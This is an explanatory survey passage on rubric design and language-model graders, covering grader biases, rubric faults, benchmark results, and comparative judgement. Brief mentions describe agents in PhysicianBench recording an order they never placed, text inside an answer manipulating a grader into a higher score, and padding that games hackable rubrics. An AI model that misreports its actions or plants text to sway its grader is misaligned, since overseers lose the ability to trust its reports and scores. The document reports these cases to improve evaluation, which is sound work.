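| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

The often-quoted gain of about 27 percentage points is the difference between judges' accuracy with human-written rubrics and with rubrics the models wrote themselves. It ranged from 22 to 28 points across the seven judges that Zhang and colleagues compared this way. Without a rubric, some judges did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, because the researchers had chosen pairs with misleading surface features. The gap between human and model rubrics might well be smaller on ordinary pairs.

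Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% even when it used more computation to generate up to 32 rubrics. With just two human criteria, picked at random, it reached 75%.

The models often wrote rubrics that tested the wrong things. One user asked what savings of 120,000 would grow to in 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the response to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred a response that had assumed 3%. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria each method produced matched no human criterion. Some of the unmatched criteria may have been sensible, but the judges' low accuracy suggests that many were not.

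Even with human rubrics, accuracy reached only about 85%. In one case, a judge model marked a response as failing the requirement for complete, ready-to-use code but still chose it for its better explanation. Calling a criterion mandatory may not be enough if the model also makes the final decision. Developers can have the model assess each criterion separately and use ordinary code to enforce the mandatory ones.

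A poor rubric can be worse than none. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 350 pairs of responses from JudgeBench, a set of hard questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. With no rubric, GPT-4o chose the better response 55.6% of the time. With rubrics it had written from the question alone, its accuracy fell to 42.9%. When it saw eight sample responses before writing the rubric, its accuracy rose to 66.8%.

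Shen and colleagues then refined the rubrics. If more than two of the eight sample responses met a criterion, a model split it into narrower ones, because a criterion that most responses meet does little to separate them. The method discarded criteria that overlapped with others or favoured a weak model's answers over a strong model's, and adjusted the weights so that related criteria didn't count the same quality several times. The average rubric grew from about 7 criteria to about 20, and accuracy reached 73.3%. Discarding criteria that favour the weaker model is risky, because that model sometimes gives the better answer and a criterion that detects this would be valuable.

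A model's own rubrics helped on RubricBench but did harm on JudgeBench, possibly because many JudgeBench questions have a correct answer, and a rubric written without working it out tends to reward clarity and structure instead. The benefit of seeing responses when writing a rubric fits the EvalGen study, in which people changed their criteria as they graded. But RubricBench's annotators wrote good criteria without seeing any responses, although reviewers later tried the rubrics on other responses. Someone who understands a task well can probably anticipate many of its failures, while a model gains more from examples.

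Existing rubrics can serve as examples too. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models' rubrics for HealthBench questions captured some of the general intent but missed the clinical detail in the physicians' versions. Showing a model human-written rubrics for similar questions brought its own rubrics closer to the physicians'. Developers can also test a generated rubric, as *Rubricon* (2026) does, by scoring the same responses with it and with an expert's rubric, then comparing the rankings. The judges in RubricBench are no longer the newest, so this test is worth repeating before assuming that the gap still exists.

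### Faults in rubrics that experts write

Experts also write faulty rubrics. Researchers at Snorkel AI, a company that supplies training data, asked experts to criticise 85 rubrics written by people or models, and sorted the criticisms into a taxonomy called RIFT. The first version has eight failure modes, shown here with examples from the clinic:

| Failure mode | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
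| Subjective | A vague term has no explanation | "The note is clear" |
| Non-atomic | One item contains several requirements | "The note is accurate, complete and concise" |
| Ungrounded | The grader has nothing to check a fact against | "The dose is correct", without the patient's record |
| Misaligned or rigid | The criterion has the wrong aim or is too narrow | "The note uses bullet points" |
| Missing criteria | No item covers something the task requires | Nothing about allergies |
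| Hackable | Padding earns points | "The note lists at least five possible diagnoses" |
| Low signal | Good and bad outputs score about the same | Only items that every note meets |
| Redundant | Two items reward the same thing | "The note is brief" and "The note has no unnecessary words" |

The newer version by Aich and colleagues separates misaligned criteria from rigid ones, drops low signal, and adds a ninth mode, miscalibrated weighting. The allergy example has this last fault, because points for lesser requirements make up for missing the essential one.

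Aich and colleagues report that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics weighted their criteria backwards, giving more points to requirements that a panel rated less essential. The panel was GPT-5.5 playing five expert roles, so the finding shows that a model's ratings of importance differed from the rubric writers' weights. The writers may have been right in some cases.

It is also hard to say how common the other faults are, because the counts vary widely depending on which model looks for them. When Dixit and Hosseini had GPT-5.4 look for the original eight faults in HealthBench Professional, it labelled 65.4% of the physicians' criteria misaligned or rigid. Across five models, the share of rubrics called hackable ranged from 1.6% to 41.9%, and the models often disagreed about which ones.

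Aich and colleagues deliberately damaged expert-written rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault in each. The model was right 56.7% of the time, used the label "misaligned" far too often and recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. Some of these rubrics may have had real faults, but a model that finds something wrong with most rubrics is not much use for counting faults. A statistical classifier was right 75% of the time, but it compared each damaged rubric with the original, which a developer would not have. RIFT is probably most useful as a checklist for a person reviewing a draft rubric.

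### Whether a fixed rubric can ever be enough

A careful reviewer might remove all these faults, but *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) proves that for any fixed, finite set of criteria, there is some standard of quality that the rubric cannot track at all.

A rubric estimates an output's true quality, R, with a weighted sum of its scores on n criteria, α₁c₁ + … + αₙcₙ + β, where the c's are the scores, the α's are weights and β is a constant. By the theorem, for any set of criteria there is some R that varies from output to output but has zero correlation with every such sum. The rubric's best estimate is then the average of R for every output, which is no better than having no information.

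The proof treats each criterion's scores, minus their average, as a vector, so zero covariance corresponds to a right angle. The n criteria span at most n dimensions. The space of possible standards has infinitely many dimensions because there are infinitely many possible outputs, so at least one direction must be at right angles to all the criteria. Gupta and colleagues choose R to point in that direction.

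As an example of such an R, suppose the clinic has two criteria, allergy recorded and plan given, and a note is good if it meets exactly one of them. Suppose also that all four combinations of yes and no are equally common. Half the notes that record the allergy are good, and so are half of those that don't. The same is true for the plan, so no weighted sum of the two criteria correlates with quality. But checking whether a note meets exactly one criterion identifies every good note. The theorem therefore limits weighted sums, not every way of combining criteria.

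More importantly, no clinic would hold that standard. The theorem allows R to be anything, including whether a note has an even number of words. It doesn't show that a rubric can't capture the standard doctors hold, or even that this standard is hard to approximate. Chen, Han and colleagues go too far when they write that the probability of a fixed rubric staying aligned with true quality approaches zero as tasks become more diverse. The theorem contains no probabilities and proves only that a rubric can fail for some standards. Gupta and colleagues are more careful, and present their theorems as insight into how fixed criteria can fail, not as a refutation of using such criteria in practice.

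Gupta and colleagues conclude that a model should write new criteria for each request, but the theorem gives no particular support to this either. A procedure that writes criteria and then scores the response still assigns one number to each pair of request and response. That number can serve as a single fixed criterion, so the same proof applies and produces a standard that the procedure misses completely. Their case for adaptive criteria rests on an informal conjecture that a system can find new criteria to match a new standard. To do that, the system would need some information about the standard, such as experts' reactions to real outputs.

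Fixed rubrics can fail when the work changes. If a clinic starts treating children, many doses will depend on the child's weight, but a rubric written for adults may have no criterion for recording it. Scores could stay just as high when notes omit the weight, so someone would have to read the new notes to notice the omission.

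## Model graders: how one model judges another's work

A model grader is usually an ordinary language model prompted to judge instead of write. It can be the same model that runs the agent. Its accuracy depends heavily on what developers put in the prompt.

### Inside one grading call

Suppose a patient complains of swollen ankles, and the doctor halves the daily dose of amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug, from 10 mg to 5 mg. The agent's note says to continue 10 mg. A call that checks the dose could have these parts:

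| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Decide whether the note meets the criterion, and ignore its other qualities |
| Criterion | Each dose in the note is the one the doctor decided on |
| Output | The agent's note |
| Source | The transcript of the consultation |
| Reason (from the grader) | The doctor reduced amlodipine to 5 mg, but the note says 10 mg |
| Verdict (from the grader) | Not met |

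The developers write the instruction and criterion once, and code inserts the note and transcript for each case. The instruction also specifies the reply's format so that code can read the verdict.

Without the transcript, the grader couldn't find this error, because 10 mg is a normal daily dose of amlodipine and the sentence in the note reads well. A grader with general medical knowledge would probably flag 100 mg, but that knowledge doesn't include what this doctor told this patient. The grader also needs the right source. If the developers supply the medication list and nobody has updated it since the consultation, the list will still show 10 mg and the grader will pass the note.

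Some calls to the grader include a reference answer, which is an expert's own answer to the same task. It supplies facts, as a source does, and also shows what the expert chose to include.

Developers usually ask a model grader to give its reason before its verdict. A model produces text in order, so the reason can influence the verdict only if it comes first. Soumik (2026) tested this in *Judging the Judges* on 400 pairs of chatbot answers. Requiring step-by-step analysis before the verdict raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human choices by 7.3 percentage points but had no clear effect on the other four models.

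A grader's stated reason can sound convincing and still be wrong. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading written legal answers, recommends that the grader quote the passage that earns each point and that code check whether the passage appears in the answer. If it doesn't, the grader made the error, so the system should repeat the call or ask a person rather than deduct points. The check can't show whether the grader interpreted the passage correctly, and it can't help with omissions, because there is no passage to quote.

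Finally, code rather than the model combines the verdicts into a score, because models make mistakes when adding. Nagl also advises keeping "not met" separate from "not applicable", "uncertain" and a check that could not be completed. If the grader could not read the transcript, for example, the note should go to a person instead of getting a zero.

### What different graders can catch

The cheapest grader to run reads only the final output and any source the developers provide. It can catch a missing symptom, a contradiction or an unsuitable tone, but not whether an agent reached the right answer through flawed steps or recorded an order it never placed, as agents did in PhysicianBench.

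A grader that reads the trace can find both problems. Chen and colleagues describe the first as spurious reasoning, in which flawed steps happen to lead to a correct answer. For example, the agent might copy a dose from last year's letter without opening the current list. The dose is right only because it hasn't changed, and the same shortcut will produce an error for another patient whose dose has changed.

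Traces are long, however, so they cost more to grade. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists a price of $2.50 per million input tokens for GPT-5.4 in April 2026. At that price, reading a 50,000-token trace costs about 12 cents, while a note and its rubric might take 2,000 tokens and cost half a cent. The difference hardly matters for sixty consultations, but it does for a training loop with a hundred thousand attempts. A trace grader could also penalise a sensible route only because it was unusual, so its criteria should cover steps that matter, such as checking for allergies.

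Other graders can use tools. The newsletter's grader could open each link and compare the page with the sentence that cites it, and a clinical grader could search the patient's record or a drug database. Such a grader can catch a well-written error even when the relevant document isn't in the prompt. But it needs several calls for each output, and its verdict may change when a web page does. It can also search badly, so the developers need to read its traces as well as those of the agent it grades.

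A panel combines several models' verdicts by majority vote or averaging. If three graders were each right 85% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 94% of the time. If they all made the same mistakes, the majority would still be right 85% of the time, at three times the cost. The accuracy of a panel of models trained on similar text is probably between these two figures.

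Agreement within a panel is therefore weak evidence that the panel is right. Nagl describes a study of Thai bar-exam essays in which three models agreed with each other more than three human examiners did. Where the grading rules didn't cover an issue and the examiners disagreed, 22 of 26 models gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's reading. None reproduced the minority's reading, which was also defensible. Models may be poor substitutes for people if developers want a panel to reveal that a question has more than one defensible answer.

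### Biases and what reduces them

A grader is biased if something other than quality consistently shifts its verdicts. Repeating the same call doesn't correct for this, because the bias is there each time.

**Order of presentation.** When a grader chooses between two outputs, it may favour whichever comes first or last. Norman and colleagues showed 21 models pairs of chatbot answers in both orders, so an unbiased grader would pick the first answer half the time overall. The first answer's share of wins differed from 50% by 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Qwen was also among the most consistent graders when the researchers repeated the test, so consistent results don't rule out this bias.

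Soumik tested five models and found that the win rates of the first and second answers differed by at most 4 points in each. One of those models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was 12.5 points from an even split in the larger study. Soumik used pairs of identical answers and allowed ties, which probably made position bias easier to avoid.

Researchers don't understand well why the order of the answers affects a grader's verdict, but order seems to matter more when the choice is hard. When Norman and colleagues swapped the answers, the median model changed 9% of its verdicts on ordinary chatbot questions and 17% on a harder set, although two of the strongest models were more consistent on the harder set. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and declare a tie if the verdicts conflict, which doubles the number of grader calls. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable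 Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) instead averages the difference in scores over both orders.

**Length and formatting.** Longer answers are often more complete, so a grader may treat length as a sign of quality even when the extra words add nothing. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdicts in any of the 21 models they tested. Soumik got a different result with 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the longer version more often than the shorter one by 40 percentage points, and Llama 3.3 70B did so by 44 points. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter version.

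Soumik's test is more informative about padding because the content stayed the same while the length changed. In ordinary pairs, length and quality vary together, so a correlation near zero could hide a length bias. Fifty pairs is a small sample, though, and these models are no longer current.

Formatting had a larger effect. Four of the five models preferred answers with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose, by margins of 40 to 76 points. To test whether this was a reasonable preference for readability, Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while those four models chose it between 73% and 97% of the time.

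Developers can remove formatting before grading and use code to enforce a length limit. In Soumik's study, combining a rubric with step-by-step analysis and running the comparison in both orders was the most effective remedy overall. This raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human choices by 7.5 points to 71%, at about a tenth of a cent per comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 11.5 points to reach 69.5%, at about 15 times the cost. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were too small to distinguish from chance.

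**Preference for the grader's own family.** Graders sometimes favour text from their own model or a closely related one. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research for one proposed explanation, that models prefer text with low perplexity, meaning text they find easy to predict. A model's own writing is easy for it to predict.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a model may prefer its own text because the text is better, which makes self-preference bias hard to measure. When Soumik had graders choose between answers from Gemini and Claude, their preferences varied, and they did not consistently favor the model from their own family. Graders may therefore differ in whether they have this bias and how strong it is.

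*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that telling a grader whether a text is its own or another model's biases its verdict in both directions. Developers should remove model names, but this doesn't change how predictable the text is to the grader. Using a grader from another model family is safer, especially when choosing between models for the agent. If two versions of an agent use the same model and differ only in their instructions, much of the bias should cancel out when they are compared.

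A model that grades a single output on a scale can favor a score because of its position in the list of options. Xu and colleagues varied the order of a 1-to-5 scale so that each score appeared equally often in each position. An unbiased grader would choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first only 12%. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite bias, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B chose the positions almost equally often.

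When one prompt asked for scores on several criteria, moving a criterion up or down the list also changed its average score by up to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The researchers ranked four answers to each question twice, once using scores from the usual order of criteria and once using scores averaged over rearranged lists. The top answer changed for 15% to 41% of questions, depending on the grader and dataset. Some of those changes were probably between answers of nearly equal quality.

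Telling the graders to ignore the order of the criteria made almost no difference. Including two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third. Averaging over different orders worked better. Three orders gave about 70% of the improvement in agreement with human scores that ten gave, while repeating one order ten times gave only 8%. Developers can avoid the effect of criterion order by grading each criterion in its own call.

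Five of the six graders were least biased on scales of three or five points, and more biased on a two-point scale. Xu and colleagues made the two-point scale by keeping two descriptions from a longer quality scale. Choosing between "poor" and "excellent" for a middling story is harder than deciding whether a note records an allergy, so this finding doesn't contradict the good results for yes-or-no questions in health care. All six graders were open-weight models, so the figures may not hold for the strongest commercial models.

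Text inside an answer can also manipulate a grader into giving a higher score than the work deserves.

### RAND's comparison of five grading methods

Splitting criteria, rewriting rubrics and tuning prompts all add work. RAND, an American research organisation, tested whether they improve grading. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five methods on four sets of work that people had already scored:

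- 235 persuasive essays by school students
- 48 answers to specialised biology questions
- 70 logs of agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software
- 596 chatbot replies to harmful requests, scored by how far each reply complied

The simplest of the five methods was to give a model the whole rubric and the work in one prompt and ask for a score. The second had a model rewrite the rubric with more detailed rules and examples. The third, used for the biology answers and the DNA logs, graded each item on the experts' list in a separate call and added up the results. The fourth, used for the essays and chatbot replies because they had no such list, had a model break the rubric into weighted subcriteria. The fifth used software to search for a better prompt.

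The researchers measured the average distance between the grader's score and the experts' score, as a share of the scale. For essays, an error of 13% is roughly two-thirds of a point on the scale from 1 to 6. These are the errors for GPT-4.1:

| Work | Whole rubric, one call | Criteria split up | Rubric rewritten by a model | Prompt tuned by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 13.4% | 13.6% | 13.1% | 20.2% |
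| Biology answers | 12.0% | 14.4% | 12.9% | 12.2% |
| DNA-ordering logs | 3.8% | 8.6% | 13.3% | 18.8% |
| Replies to harmful requests | 9.8% | 23.5% | 43.6% | 46.9% |

The single prompt did best or about as well as the best alternative each time. For harmful requests, the rewritten rubric more than quadrupled the error, which also shows how sensitive a grader can be to wording. Dev and colleagues suggest that extra detail may have added noise. The tuned prompts and subcriteria weights came from answers that models had written and graded, so they may have fitted those answers too closely.

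Splitting did help some weaker models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology answers fell from 26.3% to 15.5% when it graded one item at a time. Stronger models can probably handle a longer list in one call. The clinic may still want separate calls so that code can enforce mandatory criteria, but splitting may not make the scores more accurate.

Dev and colleagues also recruited three non-experts to grade the essays and three to grade the biology answers. After adjusting for differences between individual graders, GPT-4.1's error was 3 percentage points lower than theirs on essays and 1.5 points lower on biology, though the biology difference could easily be chance. Grading 47 essays took a person about five hours and cost $300, while GPT-4.1 took ten seconds and cost 19 cents.

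The study covers a useful range of work, including agent traces, but its graders were all older, non-reasoning models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, smaller versions of both, and Claude 3.5 Haiku). Current models may handle detailed rubrics better or depend on them less. The groups of non-experts were also tiny, and marking essays better than an administrative assistant is little evidence that a model could replace an experienced teacher.

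A low average error can also be misleading. With the tuned prompt, four models had the same error on the DNA logs, 18.8%, and the same statistical results to four decimal places. They almost certainly gave identical scores, perhaps the same score for every log. An error below 20% on that dataset may therefore not show that a grader can tell good runs from bad ones. The simplest method's 3.8% error is much stronger evidence that it can.

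### Can a model judge what it could not write?

A model that doesn't know the right treatment for a rare disease probably can't recognise a wrong one. Nagl cites research that supports this objection. In some of it, graders without a reference answer agreed with experts only on questions the graders could answer themselves. In other research, models that solved more problems also judged more accurately.

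Norman and colleagues' results fit this pattern. On pairs of chatbot answers where people had stated a preference, GPT-4.1 matched the human choice 83% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 matched it 85% of the time. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, GPT-4.1 chose that answer 75% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 chose it 96% of the time. A grader's own ability seems to matter much more when it has to identify the correct answer than when it has to match people's preferences.

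The usual reply is that checking work is often easier than producing it. To write the note about amlodipine, the agent has to follow a whole consultation, decide what matters and express it clearly. The grader only has to find one dose in the transcript and compare it with the note. It doesn't have to assess whether 5 mg is a good choice, because the doctor has already decided that.

A criterion can supply expertise in the same way, as the human-written rubrics in RubricBench did. Nagl reports a similar result for GPT-5 grading German law exams. Without a sample solution or grading scheme, its agreement with human graders was 0.31 on criminal law and 0.58 on public law, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With both, agreement rose to 0.60 and 0.91. But the same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement, so even closely related models may not both benefit.

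Grading can be nearly as hard as doing the task when the criterion leaves the difficult judgement to the grader. "The treatment plan suits this patient" is a yes-or-no question, but answering it takes nearly as much medical knowledge as writing the plan. "The note omits nothing important" is also hard to judge, because the grader has to read the entire transcript and decide what was important. Developers can check for this problem early by asking the grader the underlying question without showing it the agent's answer. If the grader often gets the question wrong, it needs a source, a reference answer or a more specific criterion.

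A reference answer can also mislead a grader when there are several good answers. In a benchmark of German legal cases that Nagl helped build, the model grader disagreed with people most about presentation and about results that students reached by reasoning that differed from the sample solution.

A model grader can misjudge how serious an error is even when it has the right criteria and the right answer. Nagl reports a Polish study in which a model graded three judgments that other models had written for a public-procurement exam. The grader had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, but it gave the judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. Three cases are too few to show how often this happens, and nobody tested whether an explicit rule about such errors would have changed the scores.

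## Scoring one output or comparing two

The Polish examiners and the model both marked each judgment separately. This is absolute scoring, in which a grader gives one output a number, a grade or a set of yes-or-no verdicts. In comparative judgement, the grader sees two outputs for the same task and chooses the better one. Switching a model grader between the two methods can mean changing only a few lines of the prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) uses one prompt to get a score from 0 to 100 and another to get a choice between responses A and B, with a tie allowed.

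An editor who scores newsletters out of 10 has to decide what a 7 means and apply that standard consistently from month to month. Choosing between two drafts doesn't require a fixed scale. An editor who has become stricter will judge both drafts more strictly, so comparing the old and new versions in one sitting removes much of the drift between rounds of grading.

### From choices to a ranking

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone set out the theory of comparative judgement in 1927. Most people can't say how many grams a parcel weighs, but they can usually tell which of two parcels is heavier. Thurstone reasoned that a person's impression of the same object varies over time, so people sometimes pick the lighter parcel, especially when the weights are close. The share of people who choose each object therefore indicates how far apart the two are. The method also works for qualities with no physical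 scale, such as the strength of an opinion or the quality of an essay.

Examiners began using the method for language tests in the early 1990s, and later for essays and other coursework. Most now combine the choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each piece of work a strength:

Probability that A beats B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

Suppose a group of editors compares three drafts of the newsletter and makes 30 choices for each pair. Strengths of 4 for draft A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit the results:

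| Pair | Editors' choices | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A 20, B 10 | A wins 4 ÷ (4 + 2) = 67% |
| B and C | B 20, C 10 | B wins 2 ÷ (2 + 1) = 67% |
| A and C | A 24, C 6 | A wins 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 80% |

Real choices rarely fit this neatly, so software looks for the strengths that make the observed choices most likely. The first two rows are enough to predict the third, so the editors don't have to compare every pair. With 20 drafts, that would take 190 comparisons.

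The predictions depend only on the ratios between strengths, so strengths of 40, 20 and 10 would give the same predictions. This means the strengths can't show whether the three drafts are all excellent or all unusable. The model also assumes that quality lies on a single scale. If most editors preferred A to B, B to C and C to A by the same margin, it would give all three drafts the same strength and hide the editors' clear preferences.

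The method works the same way with model graders. *From Weights to Words* (2026) collects about 30 model judgements for each option, shows every pair in both orders, discards verdicts that change with the order and fits a Bradley–Terry model to the rest.

### Lawyers try both methods

Testing which method is more accurate is hard because it requires another way of knowing which output is better. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by creating answers intended to differ in quality. They took 30 tasks that the legal AI company Harvey had designed to resemble work at large law firms, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief or a checklist for closing a deal. They then had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers that were meant to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six dimensions, including analytical depth, precision and nuance.

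The graders were 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with an expert-written rubric or chose the better answer in each of the three pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

| Measure | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
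| Win rate of the higher-quality answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The rank correlation is 1 when the lawyers' pooled judgements on a task put the three levels in the intended order and −1 when they reverse it. Swapping two neighbouring levels gives 0.5. The win rate is based on individual judgements, and random guessing would give 50%.

The 0.908 is a poor guide to how well one lawyer can choose, because about 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each were right 67% of the time and made mistakes independently, their majority would be right about 93% of the time. Pooling rubric scores helps less when the rubric doesn't capture the difference, because every lawyer who uses it misses the same thing. A clinic with one doctor to compare pairs of notes should expect accuracy closer to 67%.

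The rubrics seem to have done badly because most of their criteria didn't separate the levels. When Yang and colleagues compared two answers from different levels one criterion at a time, the answers earned the same points about three-quarters of the time.

Model graders showed the same pattern. All eight that the researchers tested had a higher win rate when they compared answers than when they used the rubric. These are the results for four of them:

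| Grader | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

With the rubric, all four did worse than guessing. For GPT-5.4, this was largely because of penalties. It gave excellent answers more positive points than intermediate ones on average (10.3 against 9.4) but also deducted more (3.0 against 1.9), so the intermediate answers scored slightly higher. A longer answer probably gives the grader more to penalise.

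Comparison has also helped outside law. *MENLO* (2025) tests whether models' answers in 47 languages read as if a native speaker had written them. Graders predicted people's preferences up to 18% more accurately when they saw two answers at once than when they scored each answer alone, even though they had a detailed rubric in both cases.

### Length and other objections

In 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons, the answer meant to be better was also the longer one. A grader that always chose the longer answer would have scored higher than the lawyers and every model in the table. Claude Opus 4.8's 89% could therefore reflect legal judgement, a preference for longer answers, or both.

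Yang and colleagues tested the effect of length by generating new versions of the weaker answers that were longer than the excellent ones. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 of these altered pairs. They chose the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% in the original pairs.

If being longer helps the excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it, about two-thirds of the lawyers' original advantage over guessing was associated with length, and they would pick the excellent answer about 57% of the time if both answers were equally long. That is not far above the rubrics' 54.2%, although the two figures come from different sets of judgements and the rubrics' figure wasn't adjusted for length. Longer answers may also be more useful, since a longer memo may cover an exception that a shorter one leaves out. The weaker answers may likewise have gained useful content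 when they were lengthened.

Nagl raises two further objections. First, because the quality levels came from prompts, all six dimensions rose and fell together. Real answers also differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are designed to record those differences. Second, nobody had validated the rubrics on graded answers, so their poor results may not apply to better rubrics.

One test by Yang and colleagues partly addresses the first objection. They generated answers with mixed profiles, such as excellent analysis with mediocre precision, and had GPT-5.4 judge 1,500 pairs. Comparison still did better, with a win rate of 58% against 45%, but no lawyers judged these pairs. The second objection seems stronger. In five of the rubrics, 67 of the 84 items matched one of the six dimensions, but most of those concerned completeness, so the rubrics probably awarded few points for judgement or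 nuance.

*Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026) gives a different result with real student work. A model graded final exams in four subjects from leading US law schools. With the professor's detailed rubric, its grades correlated with the professor's own at up to 0.93. According to Nagl, comparing exams in pairs with the same rubric did no better than scoring them one at a time. The rubric's content may therefore matter more than whether the model scores or compares. RubricBench also suggests this, since its judges compared two responses and still needed a human-written rubric to choose well.

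A study of exam grading also suggests caution about comparison. In *Beyond reliability* (Egelandsdal and Færstad, 2026), nine examiners compared 107 papers from two Norwegian law courses, making 90 comparisons each. The rankings were very consistent, with a reliability of 0.85 to 0.89 out of 1. After the course coordinators converted the rankings into grades, more than 90% of papers were within one grade of their original, but fewer than half matched it exactly. Reviews of the papers with conflicting grades suggested that comparison had often favoured clear structure and readable prose over deeper legal analysis. However, the original grades are an imperfect standard because a single examiner had set most of them.

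Comparison isn't always faster, either. In JudgmentBench, three answers made three pairs, so both methods needed the same number of judgements. Longer lists need many more comparisons, because reaching a reliability of 0.70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per paper and reaching 0.90 takes 25 to 37. Egelandsdal and Færstad cite a study in which five teachers took 14 hours to compare 154 short science answers that they could have marked in three hours.

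### What each method tells developers

Comparing two outputs works well during development, when the usual question is whether a change helped. The clinic can generate notes for its sixty consultations under both the old and new instructions, then have doctors choose the better note from each pair. Suppose the new version wins 39 of the sixty pairs. If the two versions were equally good, the chance of it winning at least that many would be less than 2%.

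Doctors' choices between two notes don't show the developers what to change. If 13 notes fail a rubric because they omit something the patient said, the developers have a specific problem to fix. The developers could ask the grader to explain each choice, but with only two options, a grader can easily make the right choice for the wrong reason.

In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to correct this when training graders. A second model learns from a limited set of human critiques to list the points a good critique of a particular pair should make. It then marks each point as correct, missing or wrong in the grader's critique. The grader gets a reward for choosing the right answer and an extra one for making the right points. On seven benchmarks, graders trained this way did better than graders rewarded only for their choices.

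Forcing a choice can also produce a winner when two outputs are nearly equal. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini gave two sets of answers average scores only 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on a 10-point scale. When they had to choose, they still picked winners, but the winner often changed when the researchers repeated the question. Developers can allow ties, or count a win only if the result stays the same when the comparison is repeated.

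In the run-time loop, the agent often has only one draft and needs feedback on what is wrong with it. If it writes several, a comparison can pick the best, but finding a remaining fault in that draft, such as a dead link, requires a stated criterion.

*UniCreative* (2026) argues that, in the training loop, a score such as 8 out of 10 is ambiguous without a fixed point of reference, and that comparisons depend less on how difficult each request is. It also argues that comparing two texts reduces the reward for padding, though the lawyers' response to longer answers gives some reason to doubt that.

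### Fiction and marketing copy

Creative writing seems well suited to comparison, because readers can often say which story they prefer even when they can't list what makes a story good. Absolute scores from a model can be almost useless here. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 100 short stories by people and 100 by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An open model graded every AI story 5 out of 5 for creativity and gave the human stories an average of 4.90. Human readers gave the AI stories an average of 3.27 and the human stories 3.16, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

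The grader's creativity scores would not have helped a developer choose among those five models. On the stories written by people, its scores for surprise had almost no correlation with readers' scores (0.01). It did best on elaboration, or level of detail, but the correlation was still only 0.31. The study tested only one grader, so stronger models may do better.

A forced choice would separate the stories, but the grader could still choose the worse one. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested graders on 1,800 pairs of texts in eight genres, including fiction and promotional writing. It excluded texts with factual or serious grammatical errors and pairs with large differences in length, so that graders had to judge creativity, style and emotional effect. Fourteen general-purpose models agreed with the human preference 53.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

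A much smaller model, trained to predict preferences and to reason before choosing, reached 81.8% accuracy on the English pairs. On promotional writing, its accuracy was 76% in English but 56% in Chinese, so a company selling in both languages would need to check the grader separately in each.

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer graders on a sample of these pairs. GPT-5.2 was right 53% of the time without a rubric and 57% with one, while Qwen3-32B, an open model, was right 64% of the time either way. Today's strongest models have not yet been tested on this sample.

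Some sets of stories are easier to judge. In *LitBench* (2025), which measures quality by Reddit upvotes, ten models from 2024 and 2025 chose the preferred story between 58% and 73% of the time. People also disagree about fiction, which limits how well any grader can do. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, describes a creative-writing test on which experts' agreement was only 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

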